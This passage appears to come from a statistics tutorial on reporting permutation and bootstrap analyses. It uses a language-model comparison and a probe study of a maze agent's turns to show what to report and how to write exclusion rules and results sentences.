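Chandrahas compared nine language models on a general-knowledge test and corrected the p-values for all 36 pairwise comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, and the other five all had an adjusted p-value of 0.0036. That is 36/10,001, the smallest adjusted p-value possible with 10,000 shuffles, so the evidence may not have been equally strong for all five.

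### What to report

A reader should be able to reconstruct the analysis from these entries, filled in here for the mazes.

| Item | Entry for the maze study |
|---|---|
| Claim | The mean gap over mazes from this generator, for one trained agent and for mazes in the probe's fitting data |
| Independent unit | The maze |
| Counts at each level | 1 agent, 8 mazes, 80 test episodes and 2,000 decisions, plus the number of fitting episodes |
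| Resampling rule | None, since the t interval uses the eight gaps directly. For a bootstrap, state which units were drawn and how many times |
| Shuffle rule | Whole turn sequences swap within a maze, and an episode may keep its own. 9,999 shuffles, null mean 0.54 |
| Refitting and searches | Nothing refitted. Layer and lag fixed before testing, with a list of every alternative tried |
| Exclusions | The rule, the number of episodes it removed, and the result with and without them |
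| Seeds | 8 for the mazes, 80 for the agent's sampling, 1 for training, and the seed for the shuffles |
| Analysis code | The exact version, and the command that turns the log into the reported numbers |

Krishnamachari recommends writing the exclusion rule before running anything and never basing it on the outcome. A crashed episode can be a result. If the agent crashes mostly when it is lost, dropping the crashed episodes removes the ones where its turns may be hardest to predict.

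Her paper could then report: "In eight generated mazes, a frozen probe predicted 60% of turns, compared with 54% when we swapped turn sequences between runs of the same maze. The mean gap was 6 percentage points (95% t interval 2.5 to 9.5; sign-flip p = 0.016), and gaps in individual mazes ranged from −2 to 12."
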